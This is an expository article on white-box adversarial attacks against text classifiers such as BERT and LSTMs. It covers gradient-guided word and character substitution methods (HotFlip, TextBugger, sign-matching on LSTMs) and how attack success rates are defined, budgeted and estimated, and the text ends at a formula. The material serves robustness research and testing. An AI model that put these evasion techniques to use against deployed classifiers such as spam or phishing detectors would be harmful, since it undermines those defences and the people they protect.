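# White-box adversarial attacks on text classifiers and their success rates

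## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and white-box access

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a label using numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. An adversarial attack starts from a text that the network labels correctly and searches for a small change that makes the network mislabel it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the network's parameters and can use them to calculate which changes shift its output most towards a wrong label. Researchers rate an attack mainly by its success rate, which is roughly the share of texts on which the search succeeds. They call the classifier under attack the victim model.

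Some of the first adversarial attacks targeted spam filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published by the US standards agency NIST, dates the earliest demonstrations against these filters to 2004. Attacks on neural networks followed in 2013, using images, and most of the field's mathematics comes from that work. Much of the later research on text tries to adapt this mathematics, though it fits text badly.

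### One review, from text to label

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of attacks, gives the example of a film review that reads "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, rates the review positive with 99% probability. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" makes the classifier rate it negative, with a probability that rounds to 100%.

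To compute the first of those figures, the software starts by splitting the review into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The five common words here probably become five tokens. Each token has a numbered place in the model's vocabulary. Its one-hot vector is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at that place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a large table of numbers picks out one row, called the token's embedding, which the model uses to represent the token. In the standard small version of BERT, an embedding has 768 entries, so the five words become 3,840 numbers, not counting the marker tokens that BERT adds.

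After the embedding step, all the computation is continuous arithmetic. The network's layers combine the embeddings with one another and produce one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. With two classes, a 99% probability for "positive" means that its logit is about 4.6 higher than the logit for "negative", and an attacker has to eliminate that difference to change the label.

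Some networks work on characters and have no table of word embeddings. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) introduced one such design in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. It takes the first 1,014 characters of a text and encodes each as a one-hot vector over an alphabet of 70, except for spaces, which become vectors of zeros.

### The loss and its gradient

The loss measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.01 for the original review and above 5 for the "Spotless" version. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed texts, while a white-box attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the text to raise the loss.

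The gradient is what makes this search efficient. Write $J(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on text $x$ with correct label $y$, and $e_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th token, a list of $d$ numbers. The gradient with respect to that token is

$$\nabla_{e_i} J(\theta, x, y) = \left( \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_{i1}}, \ldots, \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_{id}} \right).$$

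Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if one number in the embedding increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. Large entries mean that the prediction is sensitive to that word, and their signs show which direction of change increases the loss. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the words at once, which is why Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) could base a fast synonym attack on them in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*. However, a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to an embedding, and the change from "Perfect" to "Spotless" may not be small.

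Attackers can use a different loss from the one used in training. A common choice is the margin loss, which is the original class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, or zero if that difference is negative. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) preferred it in *TextGrad* because it reaches zero only when the original class no longer leads, at which point the attack can stop trying to change the label and focus on making the text fluent.

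### What counts as an adversarial example

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles et al., 2021) gives the standard definition. Let $h$ be the classifier and $x$ a text that it labels correctly, so that $h(x) = y$. An adversarial example is a text $x'$ that is imperceptibly close to $x$ but has $h(x') \neq y$. "Close" means that $\rho(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ for a chosen distance $\rho$ and limit $\epsilon$. This condition is meant to preserve the text's meaning, since rewriting a positive review as a negative one and getting the label "negative" is not an attack. For text, most of the difficulty is in choosing $\rho$.

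An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels, as when classifying reviews as positive or negative. With a four-topic news classifier, an untargeted attack on a sports story can succeed with any of the other three topics, but an attack targeting "Business" succeeds only with that label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the best untargeted attack succeeds at least as often on the same texts with the same permitted edits.

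### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can run the whole calculation above, forwards to get the logits and backwards to get the gradient. NIST's broader definition of white-box access also includes knowledge of the training data, but a plain gradient attack needs only the network's architecture, parameters and tokenizer.

An attacker without the parameters may still be able to submit texts and get class probabilities back. This is the score-query setting, in which TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), found "Spotless". TextFooler deletes each word in turn, records how much the probability of the correct class changes, and then tries synonyms for the words that mattered most. Jin and colleagues remark that someone with the gradients could simply inspect them to find the important words.

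An attacker who sees only the label learns less from each query. If the service still returns "positive" after an edit, the attacker can't tell whether the classifier's confidence fell from 99% to 98% or to 51%. Attacks that use scores and attacks that use only labels are both black-box, meaning the attacker can only query the model. Terms vary, and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) calls the first kind "soft-label" and the second "hard-label".

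In a transfer attack, the attacker uses full access to one model to create adversarial examples, then tries them on the target model. This approach has a long history with images. For text, *SEP-Attack* (2026) identifies only a few recent methods, all of which attack several substitute models together, and notes that differences in tokenisation make transfer harder.

Developers have white-box access to their own models. In a typical case, *WADBERT* (January 2026) reports testing a detector of malicious web requests with four query-only attacks and one that ranks words by gradient. The gradient-guided attack had the highest success rate on both datasets, and the detector's accuracy across the attacks ranged from 63% to 84%. Anyone has white-box access to a classifier whose weights are public, and Morris and colleagues released their library with 82 trained models to attack.

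In an intermediate case, probably a common one, a company downloads an open-weight language model, trains it further on its own data and keeps the result private. Outsiders then know the starting point but cannot compute gradients through the finished classifier. They would naturally train a substitute from the same starting point and hope that attacks on it also work on the real classifier. NIST describes a similar attack on Proofpoint's email protection, in which researchers trained a shadow model and used what they learned from it to evade the real system.

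Attackers outside research may not use white-box optimisation. NIST describes a case in which analysts examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. A white-box success rate is therefore a poor predictor of what criminals will do.

Testers instead use white-box attacks to learn how a model performs in the worst case. An attacker who has the parameters can run the model privately, as often as the hardware allows, and so can imitate any query-only attacker and also use gradients. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best possible query-only attack with the same permitted edits. However, a poorly designed white-box attack can fail on a fragile model, and its low success rate would then not be evidence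 that the model is safe.

### Why image attacks do not carry over

A pixel is a number on a fine scale, so changing it by one step produces another valid image that looks the same. Thousands of these steps, each in the direction given by the gradient, change the classifier's label without visibly changing the image.

Text lacks two properties that gradient-based attacks on images rely on. Guo and colleagues identify the first obstacle as the discreteness of text. A small change to the embedding of "Perfect" produces a point that corresponds to no word, so the attacker has to jump to another word's embedding, which may be far away and in a different direction from the one the gradient indicates. Their second obstacle is the lack of a good measure of distance. Inserting "not" changes only one token but can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards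 a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, make a similar criticism of the measures that image researchers use. For instance, counting changed positions treats "spotless" and "dreadful" as equally distant from "perfect".

Changes to text are also visible, because a reader who compares the two versions will find the changed word. The closest exception is the homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different code, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". Other attacks have to rely on changes that readers can see but don't mind.

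*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to text. The method had previously made an image network classify a panda as a gibbon. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every input number, keeps only the signs, and shifts each number by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss: $\Delta x = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. The target was the character-level network of Zhang and colleagues, trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. The text was a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle, which the network correctly classified as "Means of Transportation".

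The label flipped to "Company", but the new text contained strings like "aisaaadualepurposec", with stray letters in place of spaces. The encoding seems to explain this. A letter's vector has a single 1, which is still the largest entry after small shifts, so the vector converts back to the same letter. A space is all zeros, so any upward shift turns it into a letter. The upward shifts are all the same size, and if ties go to the first letter of the alphabet, that would explain the many a's in the text.

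Altering only the characters with the largest gradients did less damage to the text, but still produced "dual purboce matorcycle". Liang and colleagues concluded that the gradient could help identify what to change but could not be applied directly to the text. They collected the phrases on which the gradient was largest across the training texts of each class, and inserted those phrases into other texts where they read naturally. For the class "Building", the most frequent such phrase was "historic". Adding that one word to an article about the Ugandan stock exchange moved the network from 99.7% "Company" to 88.6% "Building", a targeted attack that left the sentence readable. Another insertion added "boring" to a positive film review and turned the label negative, though in that case the network's new label is less clearly wrong. *HotFlip* (2017) soon replaced this half-manual procedure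 with an automatic rule for choosing swaps from the gradient.

### The recurring datasets and victim models

Most published success rates were measured on a handful of public datasets. Zhang and colleagues assembled AG News and the Yelp set. SST-2, MNLI and RTE are part of *GLUE*, a collection of language-understanding tests by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018). The MR and IMDB sizes and the average lengths below come from Jin and colleagues.

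| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Classes | Training / test texts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news item: world, sports, business, science and technology | 4 | 120,000 / 7,600 | 43 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 67,000 / 1,800 | – |
| MR | The same, for another set of short film reviews | 2 | 9,000 / 1,000 | 20 |
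| IMDB | The same, for full-length film reviews | 2 | 25,000 / 25,000 | 215 |
| Yelp | Whether a customer review is positive or negative, judged by its stars | 2 | 560,000 / 38,000 | 152 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open another | 3 | 393,000 / 20,000 | 11 |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 2 | 2,500 / 3,000 | – |

Many attacks are allowed to change up to a quarter of the words in a text, so they can change more words in longer texts. The limit is five words in an average MR review and about 54 in an average IMDB review.

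The victim models fall into three generations. The oldest are character-level networks like the one above and word-level networks from the same period. BERT and its relatives came next. Researchers train these models to predict hidden words in large amounts of text, then fine-tune them (train them further) for each task. The BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Its clean accuracy was 86.0% on MR and 94.2% on AG News. Hou and colleagues added larger versions of two successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

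The most recent classifiers are general-purpose language models with a classification head. Such a model normally ends in a matrix that produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) replaced that matrix with a small one that produces a score for each class, then fine-tuned the result on 20,000 examples per task. They did this with two open-weight families, Pythia (classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). On IMDB, the smallest Pythia classifier reached 86% clean accuracy and the largest about 96%, so the same attack can be run on models that can all do the task but differ in size by more than a factor of a thousand.

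## What the attack success rate counts

Even the largest Pythia classifier mislabels some IMDB reviews before any attack. To separate these errors from the ones an attacker causes, the attack success rate (ASR) covers only the texts that the victim model classifies correctly before the attack. It is the fraction of those texts that the model misclassifies afterward.

### The definition and its denominator

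Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write the definition out for image classifiers, but nothing in it is specific to images. With $h$ again standing for the classifier, let $y_i$ be the correct label of text $x_i$, and $x'_i$ the text that the attack returns. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of texts with } h(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } h(x'_i) \neq y_i}{\text{number of texts with } h(x_i) = y_i}.$$

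*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of the TextAttack library's documentation, shows a small run of DeepWordBug, an attack that alters a few characters at a time. The target is an LSTM network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The model mislabels 43 of the 200 reviews before any attack, so the software skips those and attacks the other 157. The attack changes the model's label on 128 and fails on 29, so the attack success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%.

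The 43 initial errors have to be excluded because, as Howe and colleagues explain, if the model also got the unaltered text wrong, a mistake on the attacked version might come from a lack of capability rather than a lack of robustness. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks, uses the same definition so that a model's ordinary errors don't inflate the rate.

Other papers leave the denominator unclear. Hou and colleagues divide by "the total number of attacked examples", which matches the standard definition only if they attacked no examples that the model already misclassified. *PivotAttack* (2026), which presents a label-only attack, reports the "proportion of successfully misclassified examples", which could mean a proportion of all examples or only of those the model first classified correctly. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial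 Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, use both denominators. They first define the rate over all test examples, but for their experiments they define it over the correctly classified ones, so that clean accuracy does not confound the results. The evaluation code of OpenAttack, another software library, divides the number of successes by the number of texts it receives. It does not remove texts that the model already misclassified, so users have to remove them beforehand.

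Dividing the 128 successes by all 200 of TextAttack's reviews gives a rate of 64%. Counting every review the model ends up getting wrong, including the 43 that were not attacked, gives 171/200, or 85.5%.

### Converting between success rate and accuracy

Some papers report accuracy before and after an attack instead of an ASR. Suppose a tester has $N$ texts, the model gets $C$ of them right, and the attack flips $S$ of those. Clean accuracy is $C/N$ and after-attack accuracy is $(C-S)/N$, so

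$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{after-attack accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}} = \frac{S/N}{C/N} = \frac{S}{C} = \mathrm{ASR}.$$

This only works if both accuracies come from the same texts. A tester who measures clean accuracy on the full test set but attacks only a sample will get an approximation.

The formula is also correct only if initial errors stay errors. They may not when an attacker adds the same string to every text, because the string can correct some predictions by accident. For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 texts right and the string flips 45 of them but corrects 5 others, accuracy falls to 50%. The formula then gives an ASR of 44%, though the string flipped half of the correct predictions.

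Hou and colleagues report both kinds of figure for BERT on SST-2. Their TextGrad attack reduced accuracy from 93.14% to 6.04%. The formula gives (93.14 − 6.04) / 93.14, or 93.5%, which matches the success rate they report. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 sentences, and a model that classified 1,696 correctly before the attack and 110 after it would produce all three percentages. The formula also reproduces their rates for three query-only attacks to within about 0.01 percentage points. They therefore divided by the number of sentences classified correctly before the attack, despite what their wording may suggest.

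ASR and after-attack accuracy can rank two models differently. For example, if an attack reduces one model's accuracy from 95% to 19% and another's from 60% to 15%, the ASRs are 80% and 75%. The second model looks more robust by ASR, even though it classifies fewer texts correctly both with and without the attack.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) gives the counts for several classifiers attacked with TextBugger, each on 498 texts. One classifier got 236 texts right before the attack and 128 of those wrong after it, for an ASR of 54% and an after-attack accuracy of 21.7%. Another got 454 right before the attack and 335 of those wrong after it, for an ASR of 74% and an after-attack accuracy of 23.9%. The first classifier looks better on ASR alone, but it misclassified more than half of the texts before the attack.

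An extreme case is a classifier that labels every text "positive". No edit can change its answer, so its ASR is 0%. If half the texts are positive, its accuracy under attack is 50%, about eight times that of the BERT model above. Neither figure shows that the classifier is useless, so an ASR should be reported alongside the clean accuracy.

### Related measures

A targeted success rate counts only flips to the class that the attacker chose. Testers have to leave out texts that already belong to that class. TextAttack's code treats the goal as met for these texts, so including them on a news dataset with four equal classes would put the success rate at 25% before the attack changed anything. The rate also depends on the pair of classes, since moving a text from "Business" to "Science/Technology" may be much easier than moving it to "Sports". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish the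 average over all pairs from the hardest pair when they discuss how large a change a targeted attack needs. The same distinction makes sense for success rates.

Some tests count an attack as successful only if the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer reaches a set level. When *HotFlip* set that level at 0.9 for a news classifier and allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters, the attack still succeeded on more than 90% of texts. TextAttack has an option that looks similar but counts an attack as successful once the correct class's score falls below a threshold. This can be a weaker requirement than changing the label. With four classes and a threshold of 0.4, scores of 0.39 for the correct class and 0.21, 0.20 and 0.20 for the others would count as a success, although the label has not changed.

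For a universal trigger, a fixed string that an attacker adds to many texts, the success rate is the share of those texts that it flips. Howe and colleagues instead optimised a separate string for each text, which they note makes the attack very strong. The two rates can differ widely. For example, if each of five reviews can be flipped by some string, but no string flips more than two of them, the per-text rate is 100% while the best universal trigger reaches at most 40%.

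Alongside the success rate, papers often report the average share of words changed and the average number of queries, or times the attack ran the model. In TextAttack's run of 200 reviews, successful attacks changed an average of 15.5% of the words, about three in a typical review, and made an average of 32.7 queries. For a white-box attacker, the query count matters only as a measure of computation, and it is incomplete because it leaves out the backward passes.

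Meng and colleagues treat a higher share of replaced words as a sign of a more robust model, because the attacker had to do more. I would be more cautious about this reading when the average covers only successful attacks.

A stronger attack can then look worse. Suppose a weak attack flips 30 easy texts by changing one word in each, while a stronger one flips the same 30 with one word each and another 60 with three words each. The stronger attack averages 2.3 changed words per flipped text and the weak one averages 1, though the stronger attack is at least as good on every text.

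### The budget behind a rate

An ASR is incomplete without the perturbation budget, the most the attack was allowed to change. Hou and colleagues attacked the same BERT model on SST-2 under six budgets. The table gives the ASR, in percent, for TextGrad and for two query-only attacks, BERT-Attack and BAE-R, which take their replacement words from a language model.

| Words the attack may change | TextGrad | BERT-Attack | BAE-R |
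|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.56 | 19.40 | 20.11 |
| 10% | 56.78 | 43.99 | 53.60 |
| 15% | 77.73 | 72.35 | 70.46 |
| 20% | 88.74 | 84.85 | 81.31 |
| 25% | 93.51 | 86.44 | 86.62 |
| 30% | 95.81 | 92.03 | 89.03 |

The same attack on the same model succeeds on a third of the sentences or on nearly all of them, depending on the budget. The budget can also change which attack ranks higher. BAE-R's success rate is almost ten points above BERT-Attack's at a budget of 10% and three points below it at 30%, so testing only one budget could make either attack look stronger.

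For images, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fix the success rate at 90% and report the smallest distortion that achieves it. At the same 90% threshold, the table shows that TextGrad needs a budget between 20% and 25% of the words, and BERT-Attack needs one between 25% and 30%. BAE-R does not reach 90% even with a budget of 30%.

The unit used to limit edits also matters. Meng and colleagues let their attack replace up to 20 words in any text, which is nearly half of an average AG News item but only about 9% of an average IMDB review. Hou and colleagues capped TextGrad's edits at a quarter of the number of words in the text. Because TextGrad edits tokens and the attacks they compared it with edit words, this gave TextGrad a budget no larger than the others'.

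Rules about meaning and grammar also limit an attack, as does its allowed running time. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) complain in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that attack papers have no shared definition of success that would settle such rules.

### Sampling error

Testers usually attack a sample of texts, so the ASR they measure is an estimate. If the measured rate is $p$ and the attack ran on $n$ texts, the usual 95% margin of error is

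$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 90%, the margin of error is about ±2 points on 1,000 texts and ±8 points on 50. Here $n$ includes only the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. TextAttack's example started with 200 reviews, of which 157 were attacked, so its 81.5% success rate has a margin of about ±6 points.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack flips all 50 texts, the formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. The Wilson interval, which Howe and colleagues use for one of their tasks, is more accurate in these cases. For 50 successes out of 50 it runs from about 93% to 100%, and for 45 out of 50 from about 79% to 96%.

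A comparison between two attacks can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest if both attacks ran on the same texts. If one attack flips 900 of 1,000 texts and another flips 880 of a separate 1,000, the margin of error on the two-point difference is about ±2.7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. If both attacks ran on the same 1,000 texts, only the texts where their outcomes differ matter. If 30 texts were flipped only by the stronger attack and 10 only by the weaker one, the margin shrinks to about ±1.2 points.

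None of these margins covers variation between training runs. Two copies of a classifier that differ only in their random starting values may not be equally easy to attack, and using a larger sample of texts doesn't reduce that difference. Howe and colleagues therefore repeated their classification experiments with at least three random seeds and showed the full range of results.

### Hard cases

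Suppose a model labels a negative review "positive", and an edit changes its answer to "negative". Whether the attack succeeded depends on which of the three definitions in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) is used. It succeeds under the prediction-change definition because the label changed. It fails under the corrupted-instance definition because the new prediction matches the original review's true label. The error-region definition compares the new prediction with the edited review's true label, so the attack also fails under that definition if the edited review is still negative. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that testers usually cannot measure error-region success because nobody has labelled the edited inputs.

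Attacking only correctly classified texts removes the disagreement, as long as the edit doesn't change the true label. When an evaluation also includes misclassified texts, the details of the attack matter. For example, TextGrad's loss pushes the model away from its original prediction, which may move it towards the right answer on a misclassified text.

The gold label, which the dataset supplies, may be open to dispute. *HotFlip* asked crowd workers to label AG News items that its classifier had labelled correctly. On unaltered items, the median worker matched the gold label only 87.49% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably carelessness, but a story about a technology company's profits could reasonably go under "Business" or "Science/Technology". If the gold label is "Business", an attack that moves the classifier to "Science/Technology" counts as a success even if most readers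 would agree with the new label. If the classifier had chosen "Science/Technology" from the start, that would have counted as an error, and the story would have been excluded from its ASR. Testers could reduce the problem by attacking only texts on which several annotators agree.

An attack may also run out of time or queries before it finds anything. Researchers usually count this as a failure, which is sensible but does not show that the text was safe. If 900 of 1,000 attacked texts flip, 60 survive a complete search and 40 are unresolved when time runs out, the ASR is 90%, but with unlimited time it could have been as high as 94%. Dropping the 40 texts from the denominator would give 93.75%, but this assumes that they would have flipped about as often as the rest, and they are probably harder than average. OpenAttack reports how many attacks exceeded their query limit, so readers can see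 how much the limit might matter.

Language models used as classifiers can also refuse to answer. *PivotAttack* excluded the texts that triggered refusals. This is reasonable when the model refuses the original text, because there is no correct prediction to flip. But if the model answers the original and refuses the altered version, the attacker has still stopped it from classifying the text, and the exclusion leaves this out of the success rate.

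## Choosing edits from the gradient

An attack on text has to replace whole characters or words, so the earliest white-box attacks used the gradient only to guide the choice of edit. Some used it just to find which words to change, while HotFlip also used it to pick the replacements.

### Matching signs in a recurrent network

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, which they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They first computed the Jacobian, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Each word had an embedding of 128 numbers, so the Jacobian held 128 derivatives for each word and class. They kept only the signs of these derivatives. To lower the current class's score, they replaced a word with the one in a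 10,000-word dictionary whose embedding differed from the original's in the direction that best matched those signs. If the label didn't change, they moved on to another word.

The attack changed the label of all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. The network had labelled them all correctly beforehand, so the attack success rate is 100%. However, the network had been trained on these reviews, and its accuracy on unseen, unmodified reviews was only 78%. The attack also had no limit on how much it could change and no rule about meaning or grammar. It turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into a sentence that begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

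Keeping only the signs also discards the size of each derivative. A derivative of 0.001 then counts as much as one of 10, so the word that matches the most signs may not be the one that lowers the score most.

### Inserting, modifying and removing phrases

Liang and colleagues chose their edits by building phrases up from single characters. They marked the 50 characters with the largest gradients in each training text, counted a word as "hot" if it had at least three marked characters, and joined neighbouring hot words into phrases. They inserted the most frequent hot phrases of a class, and used the hot phrases in the text under attack to decide where to edit. Adding "historic" to an article about a stock exchange changed its predicted class to "Building".

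Inserting one phrase was often not enough to change the label, so they combined several in a plausible sentence. The network classified an article about a light aircraft as "Film" after they added a false claim that the aircraft had appeared in a romantic movie. They also altered the phrases that most influenced the prediction, using common misspellings or look-alike characters. Replacing "film" with "flim" in an article about a 1939 comedy changed the prediction from "Film" with 99.6% confidence to "Company" with 99.0% confidence. Removing words was less effective, and deleting "British" from a description of a television series lowered the confidence in "Film" from 95.5% to 60.5% without changing the label.

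Combining the three types of edit could change a label when each type alone failed. For an article about parkways in Boston, removal, insertion and modification separately cut the classifier's confidence in "Building" by 27.3, 17.5 and 10.1 points. Together, they changed the label to "Means of Transportation" with 95.7% confidence.

For their main test, Liang and colleagues made 26 targeted examples by hand, spending about 15 minutes on each and making an average of 2.5 insertions, 1.0 modifications and 0.6 removals. The classifier assigned all 26 to the chosen class. They give no attack success rate, and readers can't calculate one without a count of failed attempts.

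### Ranking words and testing misspellings

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, automated the whole procedure. The white-box version of their attack ranks the words in a text by the derivative of the correct class's probability with respect to each word. Starting from the top of the ranking, it generates up to five altered versions of a word:

- a space inside it ("f oolish")
- a missing letter ("folish")
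- two swapped letters ("fooilsh")
- a look-alike or neighbouring-key character ("fo0lish")
- a word with a similar embedding ("silly")

The attack runs the classifier on each version and keeps the one that lowers the correct class's probability most. It succeeds when the predicted label changes, and it stops without success if a separate model rates the altered text's similarity to the original at 0.8 or less.

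Misspellings work well against word-level classifiers because a misspelling such as "folish" has no embedding of its own. The classifier gives it the same embedding as every other unknown word, which in effect deletes the word from the input, though a reader still recognizes it as "foolish".

The table gives the ASR in percent for three types of classifier and, in brackets, the average percentage of words changed. The toxic comments come from Wikipedia discussions.

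| Classifier | MR | IMDB | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7 (6.1) | 95.2 (4.9) | 92.3 (10.3) |
| Convolutional network | 85.1 (9.8) | 90.5 (4.2) | 82.5 (10.8) |
| LSTM | 80.2 (10.2) | 86.7 (6.9) | 94.8 (9.5) |

The order of the two neural networks on MR is doubtful. When Li and colleagues repeat the white-box rates next to their transfer results, they list 82.1% for the convolutional network and 88.2% for the LSTM.

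The TextBugger paper also tested moving the embeddings as an image attack would, then converting each one to the nearest real word. With the fast gradient sign method, this succeeded on 25% to 41% of texts. On IMDB it changed more words than TextBugger did but flipped far fewer labels, so much of the benefit of moving the embeddings seems to be lost in the conversion to words. Changing 10% of the words at random succeeded on less than 3% of texts.

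*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same two steps, ranking the words of negative tweets by gradient and then replacing the important ones with synonyms. In all these ranking attacks, the gradient helps choose where to edit, but finding the best replacement takes a separate run of the classifier for every candidate.

### HotFlip's estimate

*HotFlip*, by Javid Ebrahimi and three colleagues, appeared a year before TextBugger but makes fuller use of the gradient, estimating the effect of every possible character replacement from a single forward and backward pass.

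The method treats a replacement, or flip, as a vector. Suppose character $i$ of the text is an "a" and the attacker is considering a "b". The one-hot vector for that position has a 1 in the place for "a", so the flip subtracts 1 there and adds 1 in the place for "b":

$$\vec{v} = (0, \ldots, 0, \underbrace{-1}_{\text{a}}, \underbrace{1}_{\text{b}}, 0, \ldots, 0).$$

All entries for other positions are zero. The gradient gives the slope of the loss in every direction, including this one, so the estimated change in loss is

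$$J(x + \vec{v}, y) - J(x, y) \approx \nabla_x J(x, y) \cdot \vec{v} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

Here $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for "b" in the one-hot vector at position $i$. That entry is 0 in the actual text, but the loss still has a derivative with respect to it. The attacker therefore has a derivative for every position and letter, and picks the flip where the new letter's derivative exceeds the current letter's by the most.

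### A worked example

An imaginary classifier reads the text "aab", written in an alphabet of three letters. Its score $s$ is the sum of one weight per letter, minus 2 if the first two letters are both "c". It gives the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so it classifies the text correctly as long as $s$ is positive. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$.

| Position | Letter | Weight | Derivative of the loss at "aab" | Derivative of the loss at "cab" |
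|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1.0 | −0.119 | −0.231 |
| 1 | b | 0.8 | −0.095 | −0.185 |
| 1 | c | 0.2 | −0.024 | −0.046 |
| 2 | a | 0.5 | −0.060 | −0.116 |
| 2 | b | 0.2 | −0.024 | −0.046 |
| 2 | c | 0.4 | −0.048 | +0.370 |
| 3 | a | 0.3 | −0.036 | −0.069 |
| 3 | b | 0.5 | −0.060 | −0.116 |
| 3 | c | 0.9 | −0.107 | −0.208 |

The score of "aab" is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, which gives the correct label a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.127. Changing the first letter to "c" is estimated to raise the loss by −0.024 − (−0.119) = 0.095, the largest increase among the six possible flips. Changing the second letter to "b" is next, at 0.036. The attacker changes the first letter and gets "cab", which has a loss of 0.263, so the actual increase is 0.136.

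Recomputing the gradient at "cab" gives the last column. The derivative for "c" in the second position rises from −0.048 to +0.370, because a "c" there would now trigger the extra subtraction. Replacing the "a" with "c" should therefore raise the loss by an estimated 0.370 − (−0.116) = 0.486. The result, "ccb", has a score of −0.9, which lowers the correct label's probability to 29%, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. The loss rises by 0.978, about twice the estimate, to 1.241.

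If the attacker had instead made the two best changes from the first pass at once, the result would have been "cbb". Its score is 0.9, and the classifier still labels it correctly. Repeating the backward pass after each flip takes longer but accounts for effects that depend on earlier flips.

### Insertions, deletions and the search

HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of flips because inserting a character shifts the characters after it. For example, if a word has room for four characters, inserting an "x" after the "c" turns "cat" plus one blank into "cxat" in three flips: "a" becomes "x", "t" becomes "a" and the blank becomes "t". A deletion shifts the characters the other way.

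The estimated effect of a chain is the sum of the estimates for its flips. Longer chains would have an advantage because they move the input further, so HotFlip divides the sum by the length of the chain's vector, which is $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ flips. This correction may not matter much, since a follow-up paper, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), found that similar normalisations had little impact.

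To make several edits, the attacker can take the best one each time, as in the example, or use beam search. A beam search of width $b$ keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts at every step and extends each of them. HotFlip ranks the texts by the sum of the estimates for their edits, which is 0.095 + 0.486 = 0.581 for "ccb".

With a budget of $r$ flips, this search needs $O(br)$ forward passes and the same number of backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every possible flip at every step would take $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $|V|$ symbols.

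For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam width of 10 and a budget of 20 flips, the gradient search needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. A beam search that computes the exact loss for every candidate flip needs about 2.8 million forward passes. Trying every combination of 20 flips would take around $10^{64}$ forward passes.

### The same estimate for words

Word-level classifiers need only a change of notation. A word's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so the derivative for a candidate word $w$ is the dot product of its embedding $e_w$ with the gradient at that position. Replacing the current word $x_i$ therefore has an estimated effect of

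$$(e_w - e_{x_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J(\theta, x, y).$$

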